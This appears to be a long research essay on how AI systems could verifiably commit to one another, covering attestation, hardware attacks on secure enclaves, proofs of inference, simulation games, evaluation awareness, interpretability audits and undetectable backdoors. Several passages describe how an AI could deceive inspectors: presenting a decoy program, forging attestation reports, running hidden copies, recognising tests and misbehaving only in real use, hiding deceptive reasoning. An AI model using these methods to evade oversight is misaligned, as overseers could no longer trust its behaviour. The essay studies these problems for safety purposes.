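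Van Damme and Hurkens's result holds widely but not everywhere. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that for almost all payoffs, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation approximately survives a small amount of noise. *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (Bhaskar, 2009) describes an exception, in which the leader must first buy an essential input from a supplier who sets the price.

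Inspecting a large AI system would certainly also cost something. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of looking gives both sides the payoffs they would get if the follower couldn't look, because a follower who is sure what she will find won't pay to check. But *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds that commitment can keep its full value in contests where the follower chooses how much to pay for a more precise view. The value of commitment between AI systems therefore depends largely on whether a system can buy a quick, cheap look or has to pay for a complete inspection.

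People don't seem to reason as Bagwell's follower does. Huck and Müller had students play the game for money. With 1% noise, the number of leaders who went left rose from 13 out of 20 in the first round to 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14, and in a longer session with 11 pairs it rose from 3 to 9 over ten rounds. Followers mostly took the messages at face value. Of the 212 times a follower read that the leader had gone left, the follower went right only 16 times. Leaders learned that their moves would influence followers, and went left more often as a result.

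*The Fragility of Commitment* finds that commitment regains its value if players aren't fully rational. Noisy inspection might therefore work better between systems that act on what they read than between systems that reason that they should disregard it.

### Translucent agents

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that a rational person would become a "constrained maximiser", someone who cooperates with others she expects to cooperate. This would clearly benefit her if people were transparent, but not if they were opaque. Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly.

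Inspection that is better than chance may still be too inaccurate for conditional cooperators to do better than defectors. Suppose a fraction r of the population cooperates conditionally and everyone else always defects. When two conditional cooperators meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When a conditional cooperator meets a defector, it mistakes the defector for another conditional cooperator and cooperates with probability q. With the disk-sharing payoffs, a conditional cooperator gets 2rp − (1 − r)q on average, while a defector gets 3rq. The conditional cooperator does better if p is more than 1 + 1/(2r) times q.

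| Share of conditional cooperators | p must exceed |
|---|---|
| **Almost everyone** | 1.5 times q |
| **Half** | 2 times q |
| **One in ten** | 6 times q |

If p is 1 and almost everyone is a conditional cooperator, this gives the same threshold as before: q has to be below 2/3, so inspectors have to catch more than a third of defectors. The first few conditional cooperators need much more accurate inspection, because they meet many defectors and few other conditional cooperators. Modestly accurate inspection might therefore preserve existing cooperation but fail to start it.

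Critch and colleagues cite later work by Joseph Halpern, Rafael Pass and Valerio Capraro, in which translucency creates more opportunities for cooperation. That work assumes everyone is known to be rational, even in situations that don't arise. Critch and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic for present-day systems and institutions, but think the results could still motivate people to design more translucent ones.

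Critch and colleagues also study a program that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its counterpart will cooperate with at least that probability, and otherwise defects. They prove that when two copies meet and can search through long enough proofs, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% if q is 95%. They suggest that institutions or software that only partly understand each other might therefore also be able to cooperate. But in their model each program can read the other's code completely and the only uncertainty is the outcome of a random draw, so the theorem doesn't cover cases where one program may have misunderstood the other's code.

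### When only one side can read

Suppose B can read A, but B can change its own program without A noticing. Duclaux and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium without randomising, B's action must be its best reply to A's action. In the disk-sharing game, B's best reply is always to defect. A would therefore get −1 by cooperating, so it defects too, and B's perfect view of A benefits neither of them.

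Howard's slow program could safely cooperate with the fast one only because its author knew the fast program's rule. If the fast program could secretly drop that rule, it would defect, and the slow program's author would have no reason to make it cooperate.

The theorem suggests that one-sided inspection can support a deal if, and only if, the unreadable side would want to do its part once it was sure the other side would do its own. This is true in the preventive-war example, because A prefers peace to war once B has bound itself, but not in the disk-sharing game. People might one day be able to inspect AI systems that can't inspect them in return. Such a system could rely on people to keep their side of a bargain only if doing so suited them anyway, or if something else, such as a court, held them to it.

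One side may also be only partly readable. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) studies this in security games, where a defender protects targets from an attacker. The attacker can observe some aspects of the defender's actions but not others. For example, a burglar may be able to learn how often a guard makes his rounds, but not which doors he checks most carefully. The guard can deter the burglar by committing to frequent rounds. Committing to check certain doors carefully won't deter the burglar, who can't see whether the guard does so and will expect him to check whichever doors he prefers.

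### What ordinary equilibrium reasoning assumes

Critch and colleagues argue that ordinary game theory already assumes a good deal of mutual understanding. A Nash equilibrium is stable only if each player expects the other to play her part, and the definition doesn't explain why she would. Even if a mediator recommends an equilibrium, each player might still suspect that the other will play safe instead. They might then talk until each is satisfied that she knows what the other will do. By that point they are no longer opaque to each other, and Critch and colleagues ask why they shouldn't use the same understanding to reveal commitments, and so reach outcomes better than any Nash equilibrium.

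The argument is strongest for games with several equilibria. In the division game, where each side demands 6 or 4, a system must know a lot about its counterpart before it can be confident which of them will yield. The argument is weaker for the disk-sharing game, where each player only has to know her own payoffs.

Sustaining cooperation in the disk-sharing game requires more understanding than reaching a Nash equilibrium. To reach a Nash equilibrium, each player's belief about the other only has to be correct when the other does what she expects. To sustain cooperation, the belief also has to change when the other switches to defection. Two systems might talk for hours and predict each other correctly but still be unable to detect such a switch.

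## How can a system know that the code it inspected is the code that is running?

An AI system that wants to fool an inspector can show it a different program instead of hiding something in its own code. Clifton and co-authors suggested that advanced systems could make copies of themselves for their counterparts to inspect. When a reader asked how anyone would know that the copy was accurate, they conceded that, as far as they knew, none of the papers on open-source game theory really discusses this question. They had assumed that advanced systems might solve the problem in ways people can't anticipate, but accepted that such systems might just as well find new ways to deceive each other.

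The theory can ignore the problem because, in Tennenholtz's model, a shared computer runs exactly the files that the players submit. Real systems run on their owners' machines. In the preventive-war example, B is growing stronger and wants to show A a program that will give A half of the second prize. A then has four questions:

1. Is this B's real code, or a program that B wrote for the inspection?
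2. Is it the program that makes B's decisions now?
3. Will it still make them in the second period?
4. Does B have other copies or helpers on machines that A hasn't seen?

Existing technology can help a good deal with the first two questions and somewhat with the third. It does very little about the fourth.

### How a machine can prove what it loaded

Attestation is a signed report, usually from hardware, of which software a machine has loaded. It normally comes from a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected area in a processor that could also host confidential negotiations. It works roughly as follows:

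1. A inspects B's program and calculates its hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program. This is A's reference value.
2. When B's machine loads a program into the protected area, the hardware calculates that program's hash for itself.
3. A sends the machine a random number that it has never used before.
4. The hardware puts the hash and the random number into a report. It signs the report with a key that B can't read, and the chip maker vouches for that key.
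5. A checks the signature and the random number, and compares the hash with its reference value.

If everything matches, a genuine chip has loaded the program that A inspected. The random number stops B from reusing a report made before it switched programs.

B could still forward A's challenge to a machine running the right program while a different system negotiates. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, prevent this by adding a hash of an encryption key to the signed report. Only the program in the protected area has the matching secret key, so A knows that its encrypted messages reach that program.

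In mutual attestation, each system challenges the other and checks the reply. If each program contained the other's expected hash, neither side could finish its program first, because each hash would depend on the other. The systems can avoid this by storing the expected hashes outside the programs and adding them to the signed reports.

Even an extra space changes a program's hash, and Howard's code-comparing program was just as sensitive. This causes fewer problems here because A compares B's program with the one A inspected, not with A's own. But every software update changes the hash, so B must be inspected again after each one.

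A large neural network also runs mostly on graphics chips, which need their own protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's chips extend the protected area. The main processor and the graphics chip each produce a report, the links between them carry only encrypted data, and the graphics chip releases its keys only after the reports pass verification. A's reference value can therefore cover B's weights as well as its code. A doesn't have to keep the weights, because a copy of A could read them in a sealed environment and take away only the hash of the version it approved.

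### What recent systems prove about AI agents

Bodea and colleagues built Omega, a system that runs AI agents on protected AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips. Its reports cover the agent's code, its model, any fine-tuning, the rules it must follow, the user's request and the result. Starting a separate protected machine for each agent takes about 18 seconds, so Omega puts many agents on one machine and measures only what has changed since the last report.

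Omega also checks every message an agent sends to a tool or another agent, and blocks those that break its rules. This might suit B's promise better than a report on B's weights, because A would only have to understand a short rule that stops B from taking A's share, and confirm that B can act only through the program that enforces it.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) prove something narrower, that a public safety filter has checked an agent's answer. The developer can show users this without revealing how the agent works. The filter runs in a protected area on Amazon's servers, and each signed report covers the filter and the answer. Jin and colleagues tried changing the filter's code, the report and the answer, and the verification caught every change. Answers took 25–38% longer to produce, and checking a report took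 5 milliseconds.

Jin and colleagues also list the limits of such a proof. The filter makes mistakes, and in their test one filter caught only 54% of unsafe content. A dishonest developer can study the public filter and find ways around it. The private agent, which the hardware doesn't measure, might exploit a flaw in the surrounding program to bypass the filter. Users also have to trust any outside services. In the experiments, the agent's words came from GPT-5.1 over the internet, so the model that made the decisions never ran in the protected area.

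*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) deals with agents from different organisations. Each request carries a signed statement of the caller's current model, tools and instructions, which the receiver compares with an approved list. In a simulation of 14 kinds of attack, the full set of defences raised the share of attempts that failed from 43% to 84%. The checks on the agent's configuration mattered most when someone secretly replaced its model. This attack never worked with the checks in place, but always worked without them because the new model did its job normally and raised no suspicion.

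However, the whole simulation ran as one program without protected hardware. In the version that Nguyen and Husain released, the statement about an agent comes from the computer that hosts it, and they acknowledge that a compromised host could falsify it. Honest organisations could use these statements to notice that an intruder has tampered with a partner's agent. The statements wouldn't help A, because A distrusts B's owner, who runs B's computer.

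### What a genuine report leaves out

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of this technology, explains that attestation proves which code a machine loaded but not that the code is correct. A may also be unable to understand the weights it has verified. Even if A understands them perfectly, B's behaviour can change without any change to its program.

An agent with valid credentials may pass every identity check while working for an attacker, for example after reading a data file that contains the attacker's hidden instructions. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, call this a hijacked authorised agent. They propose monitoring the agent's actions as well as checking its identity. Once a second, software on each computer compares those actions with a list of the files, tools and connections that the agent's task requires. In one test, this comparison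 alone caught 75% of attacks, and adding known attack patterns raised this to 100%. But Li and colleagues assume that the defender controls the computers. To use this method on system B, system A would have to install its own monitoring software on B's machines or trust B's monitoring software.

B could also acquire new abilities. In Zhou's example, an agent certified to write and test code later picks up a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its program hasn't changed, so a report on the program wouldn't reveal the new ability. Zhou's certificates therefore include a hash of the agent's tools. If a tool's code is secret, though, the hash covers only its public description, and the tool's owner could change what the tool does without changing the description.

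A can ask for a new report every day to check that B hasn't replaced its program, but like any repeated inspection, this may reveal a breach too late for A to respond. Tying the disputed resources to the code would be safer. Suppose controlling the second prize requires a secret key, and the hardware gives this key only to a program with the approved hash. If B installs a different program, it loses control of the prize.

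B's owner could still switch the machine off. Neither Omega nor *PAL*M* (2026), a system that attests properties of large AI models, is designed to prevent this kind of interference. If the weapons accept commands only from the attested program, a shutdown wouldn't break a promise not to attack. But it would stop B from making a promised payment, so A might want a third party to hold A's share in advance.

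### When the owner attacks the chip

All of this assumes that B can't read the signing key in its own hardware. In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks on the protected areas of Intel and AMD server processors, all of which require physical access to the server. One group developed WireTap and extended it to newer processors as TEE.fail, and the other developed Battering RAM.

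| Attack | Equipment cost | Processors | What it gives the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **WireTap** | Under $1,000 | Older Intel servers | A signing key, and so forged reports |
| **Battering RAM** | Under €50 | Intel and AMD servers | Access to protected data |
| **TEE.fail** | Under $1,000 | Newer Intel and AMD servers | Forged Intel reports, and secret keys from protected programs on both |

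The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that anyone with a stolen signing key could pass for genuine Intel hardware while running code without protection. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) took a key from a machine that Intel's checks rated fully trusted and up to date. With it, they could sign reports about any program, whether or not it was running. They could also pass Nvidia's check by presenting a report from a different computer while their own graphics chip ran unprotected.

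Earlier work estimated that the equipment for such attacks cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts and say a hobbyist could do the same. Estimates of how long TEE.fail takes range from three minutes, in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), to about a quarter of an hour. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says that attack leaves no trace.

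For A, a forged report is worse than no report, because A would accept B's promise and give up its chance to fight even though B might be running any program. The attacks also threaten the sealed environments in which systems might inspect each other and then forget what they learned, since the machine's owner might be able to read the information stored in the visiting copy.

Chip makers don't regard this as a failure of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice, repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix for the same reason. Both companies designed these processors for data centres, where a customer worries about hackers and other customers but trusts the company that guards the building. Unlike a remote hacker, B's owner can open the server,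 and has good reason to if there is enough to gain.

A software update can't repair existing chips either. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that manufacturers would have to change the part of the processor that encrypts memory. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers resisted this type of attack, but according to Chuang and colleagues, those chips could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server design is meant to protect a terabyte. Even a small language model, with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes, so it wouldn't have fit in the older chips' protected memory. Future chips may combine resistance to the attack with a large protected memory, but Chuang and colleagues expect this type of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

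### Putting both systems in someone else's building

If the danger comes from B's access to its own machine, B could run on a machine it can't touch. *TEE Anchor* observes that a guarded data centre would make the attacks much harder. A would then need to know that B's report came from that data centre.

Often it can't. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses protected machines, says that reports from such machines in Google's cloud include no signed statement from Google of where the machine is. The developer could run Google's published start-up software in a basement and get a report that looks the same. Microsoft does sign such a statement, but customers can't check that the software underneath matches the source code Microsoft has published. Intel has designed a way for any data centre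 to sign for the processors it houses, but the tools weren't available when the developer wrote the essay.

Amazon's system, which Jin and colleagues used, is simpler than Intel's and AMD's. It doesn't encrypt memory as theirs do, and users trust Amazon to measure the program correctly. Jin and colleagues paid $0.192 an hour for a protected server, compared with about $0.01 for the smallest ordinary server that would do. The protected server costs more mainly because the protected area needs more memory. The difference would hardly matter for a system that already runs on expensive graphics chips.

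Finding a host that both sides trust may be harder than paying for one. The developer at Ritual points out that in 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records from companies and forbid them to tell the customer. Chip makers might also have to hand over keys. The developer thinks Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the master keys for their processors, but admits this is speculation. Two companies in one country may be able to ignore these risks, but if A and B belong to rival governments, any data centre or chip maker they use will be subject to some government's laws.

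They could run the same program on several hosts in different countries and compare the results. Adding hosts makes B's behaviour easier to trust, but it also makes B's weights harder to keep private. Suppose each host has an independent 10% chance of being dishonest. With three hosts, the chance that all of them are dishonest, leaving no honest host to expose a false result, is only 0.1%. But if each host also holds B's weights, the chance that at least one leaks them is 27%.

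### Proofs that don't depend on the hardware

Zero-knowledge proofs can work without trusted hosts or chips. B first publishes a commitment to its weights, a value that fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, B produces a proof that the answer follows from those weights and the given input. A can check the proof without seeing the weights.

According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), checking such proofs takes little computation, and the obstacle is the amount needed to produce them. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking the output of language models, cites a system called zkLLM that needs 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) would take more than 18 days.

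This estimate assumes a separate pass for each token. A language model can also process a finished text in a single pass, and a proof of that one pass may be enough to show that the model would have written the text. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a method for proving how a model was trained, proves the main steps of a pass over 512 tokens. Proving them took 16 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, so the time grew much more slowly than the model's size.

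Long texts are a bigger problem because the model compares every token with the others in each layer, so a text a hundred times as long requires roughly ten thousand times as many comparisons. One step in this comparison took more than half of the proving time in tests on four models with one to two billion parameters. An agent that reads long documents and reasons for hours would therefore take a great deal of computation to verify in full. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* adds that memory becomes the limit before speed does, which also restricts the size of the models that can be verified.

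These proofs can be made faster. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so that many machines can share the work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that gives less certainty but takes only milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The lightweight method is faster because it opens the values along a path through the network instead of proving the whole calculation. A dishonest system could escape this check by altering something away from that path.

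Even a perfect proof covers only the answer it comes with. B could prove that its published model recommends giving A half of the prize, and then follow another model's advice. As with attestation, the proof constrains B only if B needs it to act. If a bank or a weapon accepted only commands that came with a valid proof, B would have to use the published model to give them.

### Checking a sample

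A could also repeat some of B's computations and compare the results. Repeating one in a hundred adds about 1% to the total computation. Zhou derives that if B passes n random checks, A can be 95% confident that B departs from its declared model in at most a fraction 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of cases. This upper bound is 26% after 10 checks, 3% after 100 and 0.3% after 1,000.

To do this, A needs either B's weights or a sealed machine that holds them. The model also has to give nearly the same answer each time, which some of the models in Zhou's tests didn't do.

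A low rate of cheating may not reassure A, though, because B might need to cheat only once. If A repeats 1% of B's decisions, it has a 1% chance of catching a single betrayal. To make that betrayal unprofitable, B would have to leave a deposit worth at least 100 times what it would gain, and lose the deposit if A catches it. This might work for a supply contract that involves thousands of small decisions. It doesn't work for a surprise attack, after which losing the deposit may not matter to B.

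### Copies that nobody showed

Attestation and proofs can establish that a program is running on a particular machine or produced a particular answer, but not that no other program is running elsewhere. In the discussion of Clifton's essay, one commenter noted that even if a system opened the device it was communicating from for inspection, that device might hold a modified copy of a more powerful original. Inspectors might have to track every copy, including offline copies set to start running on a certain date.

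Suppose B owns 1,000 servers and attests to what runs on 990 of them. The other ten might be empty, or they might run a copy of B that has made no promises. A can't find these ten servers by reading the 990 reports. It would have to learn how many servers B has, perhaps from sales records, electricity use or visits to buildings, much as arms inspectors count missiles. B might also rent servers under another name.

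Hidden copies matter less if only the attested program can control the disputed resources, because then they can't seize those resources directly. They can still make plans, earn money or build new weapons outside the agreement. They might also send the attested program messages that change its behavior. A would therefore have to check how the program responds to advice from unknown senders, as well as what it does on its own.

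### Building a successor under both sides' eyes

Two systems, A and B, could avoid the question of whether B has shown its real code by building a successor to B. Suppose B claims to run program S. A and B set up an empty machine together, watch each other install S on it, and see it start. B then transfers its resources to the new machine and shuts down. A doesn't need to know what the old B was running, because the old B no longer controls anything. This resembles Dai's proposal for merging two systems, but the successor can keep B's goals, and A can have a successor of its own.

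The two systems still have to trust the tools they build with. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how to corrupt a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. His corrupted compiler would add a secret password to the program that checks users' logins. It would also recognise when it was compiling a new compiler, and corrupt that one in the same way. Thompson could then delete the trick from the compiler's source code, and it would survive in every later version, even though someone who read all the source code would find nothing wrong.

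If B supplied the compiler, both sides could watch every step and still end up with a machine that secretly works for B. To prevent this, each side could compile S with its own tools and compare the results. If the results match exactly, any backdoor would have to be in both sets of tools. The comparison requires tools that turn the same source code into exactly the same file every time, and many don't. The developer at Ritual reports that outsiders can't reproduce the start-up software for Google's protected machines, because Google builds it with its own internal tools.

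Neural networks make the comparison harder, since training the same network twice on many chips can produce slightly different weights. A and B might have to watch a single training run together, or use a proof of training like zkLLMPoT's. They would also have to agree on the training data, because either side could slip in examples that teach the network a hidden behavior.

The chips themselves might also be corrupt. A and B could buy 1,000 of them, choose 30 at random to take apart, and use the rest. If a tenth of the chips are corrupt and A can recognise a corrupt one, this finds at least one of them about 96% of the time. If B has corrupted only one chip, the chance of finding it is 3%, so the design has to work even when a few chips are corrupt.

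Finally, B has to give up what it had before. A can see money and servers arrive, but B's owner could hand over the servers and keep a copy of B's weights. With money that A doesn't know about, the owner could then rent new servers and start the old B again.

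## Can a system tell from another's weights what it will do?

Suppose A has B's real weights and knows that B will be running on them in the second period, when it decides whether A gets half of the prize. In principle, the weights, the input and any random numbers determine a neural network's output. But A doesn't have the input. By the second period B will have read months of messages, news and notes to itself, and A can't know today what they will contain.

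A could run a copy of B on inputs it makes up, but this would show only what B does on those inputs. A could also look inside the copy while it runs to find out why it acts as it does, which might help A predict what B would do on other inputs. Only a proof that B will keep its promise whatever it reads would cover inputs A never imagined, and nobody knows how to write one for a large neural network and a promise like B's.

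### Running a copy

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 in the bank and considers letting an AI from the company Bobble manage it. If the AI is honest, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If Bobble has told it to cheat, Bobble takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. She expects it to cheat, so she leaves the money in the bank.

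Bobble then shares some of the AI's code. For $7,000, Alice can now hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox and see what it would do. Bobble still cheats sometimes, because Alice would stop paying for checks if Bobble never cheated. In the equilibrium where they do business, Bobble cheats 7% of the time, because a 7% risk of losing $100,000 costs Alice as much on average as a $7,000 check. Alice checks five times in six. Cheating then gives Bobble a one-in-six chance of $150,000, which averages $25,000, the same as being honest. On average Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000.

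If the check cost only $1,000, Alice would still run it five times in six, but Bobble would cheat just 1% of the time. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that when a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle, cheap simulation makes possible an outcome that is better for both players. The players may still not reach that outcome, because there is also an equilibrium in which Bobble usually cheats and Alice walks away without checking.

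In other games, simulation hurts both sides. Suppose two partners could each gain 100 from a start-up, and one of them would then protect her share with a password. If the other can simulate her, he can learn the password and steal her share. She foresees this and turns down the partnership.

Alice's check reveals the AI's exact move, even if the AI chooses at random. Language models usually pick words partly at random, so a hundred runs would show how often a model cheats but not whether it will cheat this time. If Alice could learn only the frequency, Bobble could have its AI cheat just under 20% of the time. Alice would still do slightly better by trusting it than by walking away, but her gain wouldn't cover the cost of the check, and Bobble would average almost $50,000. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) finds that this weaker kind of simulation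 can still increase cooperation, for instance if Alice had more choices than trusting the AI completely or not at all.

### A copy that knows it is a copy

The sandbox helps Alice only if the AI can't tell it from the real job, or can't act on the difference. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much this matters in an example where a company gives an AI coding assistant 1,000 tests and, if it never writes insecure code in them, uses it 10,000 times. A misaligned assistant wants to write insecure code in real use and gains nothing by doing so in a test.

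| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing every test | Insecure programs if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Misbehaves 1% of the time, without planning** | 0.004% | 100 |
| **Plans ahead, can't tell tests from real use** | 37% | 10 |
| **Plans ahead, can tell tests from real use** | 100% | 10,000 |

B has only one decision to make, so good tests would be even more powerful. B gets 0.5 from war, 0.6 from keeping its promise and 0.9 from breaking it. Suppose A attacks if B breaks the promise in any test, and B can't tell the tests from the real decision. Three tests are then enough to deter B from breaking the promise, because any tendency to break it would lose B more through failed tests than B could gain in the second period.

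If B can always tell a test from the real decision, no number of tests is enough. If B can tell only sometimes, it can still keep its promise whenever it is unsure and break it only when it is certain. It then passes every test, and A can't reduce the risk by running more. With these payoffs, A should still accept the deal if B will be certain less than a third of the time. But a real decision may offer many clues that are hard to fake, such as a large payment that has actually arrived.

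Current models are fairly good at spotting tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of 413 tests from records of 333 real conversations and tasks. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of three major companies did better than its predecessors.

A model may be able to spot a test when asked but not think about it otherwise, or may think about it without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of cases in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone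 who read only what the models wrote unprompted would have concluded that the newer one noticed fewer tests.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a tool that translates a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, into ordinary sentences. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, 16% of the time these sentences showed signs that Claude thought it was being tested, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% in real conversations that users agreed to share.

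Models often behave much the same when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how they complied with requests. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to make it less likely to mention being tested, the model misbehaved more in some cases. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because it talked about being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. Most of these models had no obvious stake in the outcome, whereas B would gain 0.3 by passing A's tests and then breaking its promise.

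### Looking inside

A might try to detect when B recognises a test. B's weights are billions of unlabelled numbers, so researchers mostly study activations instead. Activations exist only while the network is processing something, so A again has to choose the inputs.

Donnelly and colleagues tested whether such tools can detect that a model has recognised a test when its reasoning doesn't mention it. They trained a model with 27 billion parameters to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, but not to mention the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign using ten probes, which each look for a single pattern in the activations, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. They also tried the Jacobian Lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026 and which translates activations into words the model is disposed to produce.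 None of these tools reliably predicted the sign, even though the model relied on conspicuous cues such as exam-style questions.

Heidari and colleagues found something similar in six other models. Every model's activations differed on average between tests and ordinary prompts, but the size of this difference barely predicted whether the model's response to a given prompt would mention being tested.

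Looking for a hidden aim is a broader task. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 language models one of 14 secret behaviours, such as loyalty to a particular country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained the models not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its secret behaviour. The investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

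| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| **Chat only** | 35.5% |
| **Chat, and summaries of a standard automated audit** | 30.9% |
| **Chat, and many varied texts for the model to continue** | 58.0% |
| **Chat, and altering the activations to make the model more honest** | 22.3% |

The most successful tool didn't need access to the model's internals. Tools that did need it raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. On models that had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored or misread.

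A stronger investigator might do better, since the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports another test, in which agents with Anthropic's translation tool succeeded 12–15% of the time, four to five times as often as agents without it. But B's owner could do more to hide B's aims than these researchers did. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues describe how OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning that showed deception, and the model learned to hide the signs and kept misbehaving. B's owner could train B against A's tools in the same way.

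A also needs to know what would make B change its behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether looking inside a model helps with this. In one example, 26 of a model's 30 answers misdescribed what a short piece of code does. When the experimenters renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only one of 30 answers made the mistake. An AI agent had to predict the effects of many such changes, either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools for reading the model's activations.

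None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the feature that the experimenters changed and the behaviour in question. But Anthropic's type of tool identified the feature as a cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. If A used this type of tool on B, A might learn that B was thinking about the promise and about A's weakness, but not whether the weakness would lead B to break the promise.

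The translations can also be wrong. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) developed versions that make fewer false claims, but found that training such a tool for longer can make it worse at some auditing tasks. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that auditing is hardest when the auditor, like A, doesn't know what the hidden objective is and has no examples of it.

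### What a proof could show

Proofs already work for short programs. Duclaux and colleagues wrote out their results about programs like DupocBot in Lean, software that checks every step of a proof.

Language models can also predict what short programs will do quite well without a formal proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, collected 239 programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and asked models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the comments removed and the strategy names hidden, and 84% of the time with every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict. Newer models would probably do better.

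Changing the names in a program leaves its steps intact, so a reader can still find the line that makes the program defect after its partner defects. In a neural network, the equivalent of that line may be spread over millions of weights that also do other things. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner recommend code because it can be inspected in a way that weights can't. Their question was also easier than A's because they fixed the partner's behaviour in advance, so anyone could have answered it by running the program.

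A proof needs a precise statement, such as "this program returns 'cooperate'". "B gives A half of the prize" is not precise enough, because B produces text and acts through other software. Someone would first have to define which messages and actions count as breaking the promise. It may be easier to prove something about a small program that controls what B can do, like the rule-checker in the Omega system, without explaining B's reasoning.

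### Backdoors that no inspector can find

There is also a theoretical limit on what an inspector can learn from weights. A backdoor is a hidden feature that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that whoever trains a model can sometimes plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of computation would reveal.

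"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first shows how a trainer can hide a backdoor from inspectors who can only ask the model questions. The trainer adds a component that changes the model's answer when the input contains a valid digital signature. An inspector would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original, and standard cryptography assumes that forgery is infeasible. The method works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. But an inspector who can read the model's code may notice the extra component.

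The second result covers inspectors with full access, but only for some simple kinds of network. In one kind, the trainer draws some of the weights at random and trains only the rest. A dishonest trainer can create a backdoor by secretly drawing the random weights from a skewed distribution. Even an inspector with all the weights and the training data could not tell these weights from properly drawn ones without solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

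The attack on this kind of network would fail if both sides drew the random numbers together, and nobody has proved that an undetectable backdoor can be planted in a large language model. If B's owner could plant one, A could read every weight and still not know whether a certain message would make B break its promise. Undetectable deviations of this kind can rule out cooperation in a program game.

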